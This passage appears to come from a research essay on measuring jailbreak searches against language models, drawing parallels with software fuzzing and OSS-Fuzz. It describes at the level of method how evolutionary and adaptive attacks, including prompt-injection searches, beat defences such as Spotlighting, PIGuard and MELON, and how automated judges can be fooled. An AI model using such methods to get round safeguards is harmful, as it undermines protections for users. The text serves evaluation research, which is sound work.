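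This is how a search comes to exploit its judge's errors. Suppose that out of 1,000 templates, ten work on 30% of requests, and ten others never work but fool the judge 60% of the time. Across all the useless templates, the judge wrongly marks only 0.6% of replies as successes, yet the ten highest-scoring templates are all useless. Because the search selects templates by score, it mutates these ten and produces more that fool the judge in the same way, even if no one intends it.

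*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of the same process in existing attacks. Best-of-N draws many samples, which gives the judge many chances to err. It had the highest ASR in one comparison, but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. The researchers also followed several attacks during prompt optimization and found that people did not consistently consider the replies more harmful as optimization went on.

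A second judge can remove many of these errors with little extra work, because it only has to check replies that the first judge flagged. If it accepts 5% of the first judge's false positives, the chance of keeping the useless template in the original example falls from 94% to about 13%. If it accepts half of them, the chance is still 74%. Judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge's accuracy fell to 17% on replies that all the other judges had labelled wrongly. A second judge therefore helps most if it works differently from the first, and people still need to check a sample of the replies that both accept.

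Testing on held-out requests, which the search never used, corrects for luck in choosing the best template. But if the judge wrongly counts a template's replies as successful jailbreaks whatever the request, it will make the same mistake on the held-out requests, so a final test also needs a judge that did not guide the search.

### Success rates with different meanings

Even with a perfect judge, two success rates may not measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study by Huang and colleagues that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for an older attack, GCG. For each request, the new attack sampled eight replies at each of 49 settings, such as different temperatures, and used a scoring model to choose the most promising of the 392. GCG sampled one reply per request. A request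 that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies per request at every setting to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of extra attempts. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 attempts.

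They also reran the baseline of a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. They sent each of 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a temperature of 2 and got an ASR of 83%. The best of the 17 methods had a reported ASR of 88% on this model, and most were below 60%. The exact gap is uncertain because the two studies used different judges, and such a high temperature can produce erratic text that a judge may misclassify. The result still supports using plain resampling as a baseline.

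Papers also name their measures inconsistently. Chouldechova and colleagues use "Top-1" for at least one success among K replies, while Yu and colleagues use it for the success rate of the single best template. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) distinguishes a jailbreak's strength, meaning how far it disables the model's safeguards, from its success, which is the highest judge score among several sampled replies. A template that gets one high-scoring reply by chance can therefore have high success and low strength.

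Some test requests are not harmful. The 160 requests included questions about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in the political activities category, one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were acceptable. An answer to an acceptable request raises the attack success rate without revealing any weakness in the model.

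Judge errors can also make equally safe models look different. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of jailbreaks that the judge catches and FPR the share of other replies that it wrongly flags, the expected reported rate for one reply per request is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still bias the comparison between them. Suppose both models have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each model's replies correctly. If the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the first model, the reported ASR is 60%. If those rates are 0.76 and 0.16 on the second model, the reported ASR is 46%.

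Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both suggest multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This removes false positives only if the precision was measured on similar replies, because precision falls when real jailbreaks are rare. In Gao's data, the HarmBench classifier had a TPR of 0.974 and an FPR of about 0.16. Against a well-defended model with a true rate of 3%, the reported ASR would be about 18%. Multiplying by Gao's precision of 0.835 gives 15%, which is five times the true rate. Solving the equation above for α gives the right answer, but only if the TPR and FPR hold for that target and attack.

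### Small datasets and unstable settings

Most jailbreak datasets have only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and many studies use just part of one. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58% for the success rate. This interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of requests. Randomness in replies and mutations adds more, as do judge errors.

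Their best example combines a small dataset with a biased judge. Guan and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge rated o1 safe on about 87.5% of them and Claude on 78.9%, a highly significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers rated o1 safe on 92% and Claude on 90%, a difference that is not significant (p ≈ 0.38). The judge underestimated both models' safety, but Claude's by more. More requests would have made the automated result look more certain without correcting the bias. Guan and colleagues also had larger internal datasets, so their overall conclusion did not depend on this one.

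To see how common such bias is, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and had two popular judges, StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier, label 5.27 million replies. The gap between the judges depended on the attack and the model, with biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models. Even four models descended from the same Mistral model showed different gaps. Such uneven gaps can change rankings, which would mostly stay the same if one judge were uniformly stricter. The experiment had no human labels, so it could not establish which judge was right.

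Small technical choices also affect the measured ASR. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 requests, changing details such as the chat template, the model's numerical precision and the filter for forbidden tokens. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of roughly six points, so some of the smaller gaps could be noise, but the effect of the system prompt is far too large to be noise. In another test on Llama 2, failing to account for one invisible whitespace token lowered GCG's ASR from 91% to 63%.

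Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that 50 requests can be enough to demonstrate a large effect, and that requiring thousands would exclude many academic groups. They suggest using a small fixed set for development and the full dataset for main claims. This would suit research on jailbreak search, where choosing between two selection rules may take many runs, but roughly checking whether a new operator works may take only a few.

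### Defences tested against fixed attacks

Replaying the inputs that crashed the old version is a weak test of a patched program. Many studies test defences for language models in much the same way, with a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences. Most of these defences had published attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

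Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, and an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning reached success rates of 98% and 100% against them. Most of the others address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. For many of these, Nasr and colleagues used an evolutionary search with a MAP-Elites archive, a language model as the mutator and up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares this search with one fixed attack template. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, PIGuard is a classifier that screens inputs, and MELON runs the model a second time on a dummy task to detect injected instructions.

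| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The problem is clearest on GPT-5 Mini, where only the search could show whether a defence helped, because the fixed attack never worked even without one. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting, such as Spotlighting, add no robustness. That is true of Gemini here, but on GPT-5 Mini the ASR fell from 75% to 47%, a large drop for 80 scenarios. Repeating the search would show how much of this drop is due to chance, since they report high variance between runs.

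They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. But this compares many people with a single run of the search, and the best participant who tried all 29 succeeded on only 75%. ASR also depends heavily on how it is defined. As a group, people defeated every scenario, but only 0.4% of their submissions succeeded against MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

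To test a defence, an adaptive attack has to adapt to the defence rather than to the scoring rule. Against one defence, the attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score but revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. They also assumed an attacker with ample computing power, so their results show that the defences they tested can fail, but not how well those defences protect against an attacker with little computing power.

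### What counts as one jailbreak

If a search finds 500 successful templates, they may exploit 500 different weaknesses or all exploit the same one. In fuzzing, Klees and colleagues could group crashes by the fix that removed them. Language models have no such record of small, separate fixes, so researchers need another way to group templates.

One option is to group attacks by mechanism. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, counts two attacks separately only if they differ materially in how they work, what part of the system they target, or certain conditions such as the access they need. Malicious instructions in a web page and in an email can count as one attack if both exploit the model's failure to separate instructions from data. Two attacks in the same file count separately if one relies on the model following text and the other on running code. The review counted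 284 distinct attacks. This grouping is informative, but it requires human judgement and would be slow for thousands of generated templates.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers a calculation that a program could run. It describes each jailbreak as a set of components, ignores components that all the jailbreaks share, and measures the similarity of two jailbreaks as the number of components they have in common divided by the number that appear in either. It then computes an effective number of jailbreaks,

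N = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼ, with the lower sum over all pairs i and j, including i = j,

where wᵢ is the weight of jailbreak i and ρᵢⱼ is the similarity of i and j. Suppose jailbreak A has components 1 and 2, B has components 1, 2 and 3, and C has only component 4. A and B have a similarity of 2/3, and C has nothing in common with either. With equal weights, N is 9/(3 + 4/3), or about 2.1, so the three jailbreaks count as roughly two. The answer depends on the list of components. If a search finds a new mechanism that the list lacks, the formula may treat it as a copy of something old.

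Researchers could also group jailbreaks by transfer, putting together those that succeed on the same models and requests. Repeated sampling, as in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, would make those success patterns more reliable. But two unrelated jailbreaks may both work on every weak model and fail on every strong one, so a similar pattern suggests but doesn't prove that two jailbreaks are related.

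Grouping jailbreaks by shared repair is closest to the method used for crashes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a test of how well a developer can patch a model after someone finds a jailbreak. The developer makes many variations of the jailbreak and gives them to different members of a red team. A similar approach could also group jailbreaks. With 20 jailbreaks for an open model, a researcher could train 20 copies of the model, each to resist a different jailbreak, and then try every jailbreak 20 times on every copy, for a total of 8,000 queries. If training a copy to resist jailbreak A also blocks jailbreak B, and vice versa, the two probably exploit the same weakness.

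Unlike a typical software fix, training a model to resist one jailbreak may make it more cautious about everything, in which case all 20 would seem to be the same. Each copy would also have to answer similarly worded harmless requests, to show that the repair was specific.

### A reporting standard for comparing searches

Two searches with the same query limit can have different total costs. Suppose a mutation and a target query each cost one unit and a verdict on each response costs 0.2. Search A makes 4,000 queries with one mutation for every 20, which costs 5,000 units. Search B makes 4,000 queries with a new mutation each time, which costs 8,800. With B's budget, A could have made 7,040 queries. If either search first screened its starting templates, the total should include that cost too.

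A single success rate or average also doesn't show how quickly a search works. Nasr and colleagues report the median number of queries to the first success, but leave out scenarios where the search failed. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, this median is 73.5 queries. The search succeeded on fewer than half of the scenarios, so there is no median within the 800-query limit when all of them are counted. Plotting success against total queries, with failures treated as censored, as in survival analysis, takes the failed searches into account.

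Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues suggest checking the judge by labelling about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence. If the sample consists of flagged replies, that is enough for a rough estimate of precision, but recall is harder to estimate. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 replies, 160 of them correctly, and misses harmful content in 1% of the rest. Its recall is then 62%, because it has missed 98 jailbreaks. A sample of 100 unflagged replies would contain about one of these. Sampling more heavily from replies with borderline scores would find more, but the recall estimate then has to correct for the uneven sampling.

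| Item | What a comparison of searches should include |
|---|---|
| Cost | The same total for every search, covering target queries, mutations, verdicts and the screening of seeds |
| Baselines | Repeated sampling of the unmodified requests and of the starting templates, and a version of the search with random selection |
| Trials | At least ten complete runs of each search, with the spread of results, and more if the expected difference is small |
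| Success over budget | A curve up to the full budget, with the number of replies allowed per request |
| Seeds | Several starting sets, identical for every search, with each set's success rate before mutation |
| Requests | A held-out set that the search never used, after a check that answering the requests would really be harmful |
| Judge | A different judge for the final test, with error rates from human labels for each search and target |
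| Distinct jailbreaks | The grouping rule, and the counts before and after grouping |
| Targets | Models in current use, with the exact version, date, system prompt, sampling settings and defences |
| Records | Every prompt, reply, verdict and cost, stored so that others can recalculate the results with a better judge |

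## Records of continuous testing on changing targets

Even an accurate success rate applies only to the version tested, and developers often update both programs and language models. Fuzzing researchers have large public records of testing on programs that keep changing. The records for language models are much thinner, but some laboratories and one government institute now report how much effort their jailbreaks took.

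### How bugs arrive in OSS-Fuzz

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016, and by August 2023 it had helped fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects, according to *Not In My Git Yard* (2026). A project's developers supply a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to their code. As Kim and Hong explain in *BugOss*, OSS-Fuzz then regularly fuzzes the project's latest version. When it finds a failure, it privately notifies the developers and tests older versions to narrow down which change introduced the bug. It also reruns the failing input on later versions to check whether the bug is gone.

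In *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, Zhu and Böhme (2021) studied about 23,000 of these bugs. A new project usually gets two or three reports a day at first, then a steady three or four a week. If the program never changed, reports should become steadily rarer. Zhu and Böhme attribute the steady rate to regressions, which are bugs introduced by code changes. Regressions made up 77% of the bugs, and their share rose from 20% for a project's first bug to 92% after a few hundred reports.

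Regressions may arrive at much the same rate throughout, while the supply of older bugs runs out. Early on, two or three reports a day is 14 to 21 a week, and if 20% of those are regressions, that makes about three or four. Later, 92% of three or four reports a week are regressions, which is again about three or four. This estimate is rough because the 20% applies to the first bug, not to the whole early burst.

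Zhu and Böhme count a bug as a regression if they can identify the change that introduced it, which probably explains part of the rise. Kim and Hong note that testing old versions can pinpoint that change only if the project already had a harness when the change was made, which is rarely true of the first bugs OSS-Fuzz finds.

A regression can also be old. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) analysed 44,102 OSS-Fuzz reports and found that the median bug existed for 324 days, although developers fixed the median bug within two days of detection. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) found that OSS-Fuzz often finds bugs quickly, but that large spikes in reports can surprise developers after quieter periods. The 324-day median may partly reflect bugs that were already old when their projects joined OSS-Fuzz. Either way, a tester who fuzzes only the newest change and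 then moves on will miss many bugs.

Some projects do run a short check on every change. Google's tool for this, CIFuzz, typically fuzzes each new version for ten minutes. Kim and Hong collected 20 regressions from OSS-Fuzz. AFL++ took about 22 core-minutes on average to find the quickest of these, and many hours to find most of them. The sample leaves out any bugs that a quick check had already caught. *Raise or Check?* (2026) investigates whether developers could predict which days' changes need more fuzzing.

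### More energy for changed code

Zhu and Böhme's fuzzer, AFLChurn, treats every basic block as a target but gives more weight to blocks that developers changed recently or often, according to the tool's documentation (Zhu and Böhme, 2021, *AFLChurn*). It gets this information from the project's version history when it compiles the program. The power schedule then gives more energy to seeds that execute heavily weighted blocks. AFLChurn covers all past changes in one run because an active project changes too often for anyone to fuzz each change thoroughly.

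Most code is old and never changes, which can obscure the signal from recently changed code. Suppose an input executes 1,000 blocks, of which five changed recently. If changed blocks have a weight of 1 and the others 0, the input's average weight is 0.005, barely above the 0 of an input that reaches no changed code. Zhu and Böhme therefore amplify the signal from changed blocks. They also divide energy among the bytes of each seed, so AFLChurn more often mutates those that seem likely to produce interesting inputs. They report that the approach was efficient in experiments that used more than three CPU-years on 20 bugs in 15 programs.

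Kim and Hong's independent test was less favourable to AFLChurn. They ran each fuzzer ten times on each of their 20 regressions, for up to 36 core-hours per run. AFLChurn did better than AFL++ on six bugs and worse on seven. Across all 200 runs, AFLChurn found the bug in 86 and AFL++ in 83. AFLChurn builds on the older AFL, so its schedule may have helped more than these totals suggest. But Kim and Hong gave it the exact lines the faulty change had touched, which a tester would not know in advance.

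Kim and Hong also tested reusing a corpus. They fuzzed the last version without the bug for 36 core-hours, then fuzzed the buggy version starting with only the inputs that had reached a changed function. With AFL++, this did better than a normal start on nine bugs and worse on five. For Poppler, it cut the average time from about 26 core-hours to 2.5. For YARA, a malware detector, AFL++ found the bug in only five of ten runs, compared with all ten from a normal start. Discarding every input that missed the changed functions may have removed useful seeds, as corpus minimization sometimes does, but they did not test keeping all the old inputs. For two other bugs, no old input had reached a changed function, so there was nothing to reuse.

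In *Evaluating LLM-Based Regression Test Generation* (2025), a language model found 20 bugs when it wrote tests using information about the code change, compared with four without it. But even in software, the location of a change is an imperfect guide to the location of the bug. For seven of the 20 bugs, the fix modified none of the functions that the faulty change had modified.

### Reported effort on language models

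The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models before and after release. It looks mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first system and over seven hours for the second.

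The 40-fold difference compares two kinds of work. Davies, the head of AISI's red team, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the ten-minute success used a public attack the team already knew. The second system required a new attack, according to AISI's report. The ten minutes therefore exclude the effort of inventing the first attack. The comparison does show why it makes sense to try old attacks first. If replaying them takes ten minutes and developing a new one takes seven hours, replay saves time on average as long as it works more than about one time in 42.

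Davies calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric", and it varies greatly with the task. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours.

Bounty programmes report effort from many more people. In the one described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people tried to make a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reports that they spent roughly 3,000 hours and that nobody succeeded. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the results of a later public challenge that Anthropic held, which had eight levels. The table compares these records.

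| Test | Reported effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier system | 10 minutes of expert time | Universal jailbreak, using a known attack |
| AISI, later system | Over 7 hours of expert time | Universal jailbreak, using a new attack |
| Anthropic, bounty | About 3,000 hours from 183 people | No universal jailbreak |
| HackerOne, public challenge | Over 300,000 chat interactions from 339 people | Four teams passed all levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

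The 3/n bound would put the rate of universal jailbreaks below one per 1,000 hours if every hour of the bounty had been an independent attempt with the same chance of success. But participants learn as they go, and a few experts may be far more effective than everyone else. The later challenge can't confirm or refute the bound because it had different tasks and counted interactions instead of hours.

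Expert hours also don't count automated work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI researchers used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to one system before its safeguards failed. In another test, they took about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An hour of expert time can now cover far more attempts than when people typed each prompt.

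An outsider would probably need longer than AISI to find the same jailbreak, because OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections on request. This work began in May 2025 as a continuing programme rather than a test for one launch. Anthropic also runs a standing bounty for universal jailbreaks in deployed systems, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, and occasionally adds programmes for unreleased classifiers.

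### Rerunning old jailbreaks

Developers also retest new models with old attacks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI checked it against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new automated attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

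OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how such comparisons can favour a new model. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts by telling attacker models to break earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to score badly on it. If the cybersecurity set was built the same way, part of the improvement comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed evaluations from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data, which helps show that Astra did not merely learn to refuse one attacker's style. But a fixed prompt cannot adapt to the new model, so OpenAI also used attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns. In that test, the model succeeds at a budget of *n* attempts only if it resists all *n*.

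Randomness in a model's replies adds another bias. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 prompts once each on the old model. Of these, 1,000 work half the time and 9,000 work 5% of the time. About 950 succeed, and the developer saves them as regression tests. Only about 270 of those would succeed again if rerun on the same model. On a new model with exactly the same weaknesses, 71% of the saved prompts would therefore seem to have been fixed. To avoid this, the developer has to rerun the saved prompts on both versions.

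Confirming a single fix in a language model also takes many queries. In software, one run of the failing input is usually enough, although Ding and Le Goues found that flaky bugs, which do not fail every time, cause problems in OSS-Fuzz too. For a language model, the 3/n bound requires 300 failed attempts with one prompt to establish that its success rate is below 1%. Doing this for all 950 saved prompts would take 285,000 queries.

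### Updates without a location

AFLChurn can favour changed code because the version history records where each change is. Retraining adjusts a model's weights, and every prompt runs through those weights, so testers cannot single out the old prompts that reach the changed part. The closest substitute may be the category of request. AISI notes that some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, may protect against only one category of misuse. This would help explain why one model took hours to jailbreak on biological requests and minutes on others.

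A developer may know which categories an update was meant to protect, but retraining can also accidentally weaken others. A search could therefore use some of its queries to test a small sample from every category before deciding where to concentrate. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 2% to 10%, at the 5% significance level, requires about 140 queries per category on each version. With ten categories, that is 1,400 queries on the new model, and 1,400 more on the old one if no comparable results exist. Detecting smaller changes would take many more.

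Old templates can still be good seeds after an update, but their scores may be badly out of date. Suppose a template succeeded 30 times in 100 attempts on the old version and now works only 2% of the time. If the search adds new results to the old record, the template's average stays above 10% for another 250 attempts. If the search first shrinks the record to three successes in ten, the average falls to 10% after 25. Discounting old results this way keeps the old ranking as a first guess while limiting the attempts used on templates that no longer work well. AFL++ needs this less because it can quickly rerun a whole corpus on the new program and remeasure its coverage.

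Software developers also disagree about how long an old corpus stays useful. In a discussion titled *fuzz_regex_match was not rolled back before merge* (2023), the contributor addisoncrump argued that changing a harness's input format could make the existing corpus less useful. Another developer replied that protecting the corpus would limit how much a harness could change, and that separate regression tests could catch old bugs if they returned. A jailbreak search could likewise keep past successes in a separate archive for retesting, and remove templates from the active corpus when they stop producing anything new.

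Estimates of residual risk also apply only to the version tested. A thousand failed jailbreak attempts on last month's model put no bound on the risk of this month's. If anyone can download a model's weights, however, a downloaded copy stays the same unless its owner changes it, so estimates for that copy remain valid. Existing jailbreaks also keep working on it, because the developer can no longer patch it.

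### Gaps in the field records

OSS-Fuzz records only the bugs its fuzzers found, so the 77% share of regressions may not hold for bugs in general. Published jailbreak records are even more selective. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so the times it reports all come from successful searches. It also withholds details of its attacks for safety. Companies choose which tests to publish and when. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change, and the older models it retests may be later versions than the ones it launched.

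Few of these records give a complete budget. AISI reports hours but not the number of queries, and HackerOne reports interactions but not hours. None of the figures includes the effort of building the automated attackers. If a jailbreak takes seven hours instead of ten minutes, the safeguards may be stronger, but the testers may have had different tools or chosen a slower approach. Davies expects attacks to keep getting more sophisticated as defences improve, which makes times from different years even harder to compare.

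Most importantly, these field records have no comparison arm. They don't show what a search on the same new model would have found if it had started with a fresh corpus instead of an old one, or had divided its queries equally instead of concentrating them on a few categories. Kim and Hong could make such comparisons because every version of an open-source program remains available. Researchers could do the same with successive versions of open models, or with a commercial model while its developer keeps the old version online.
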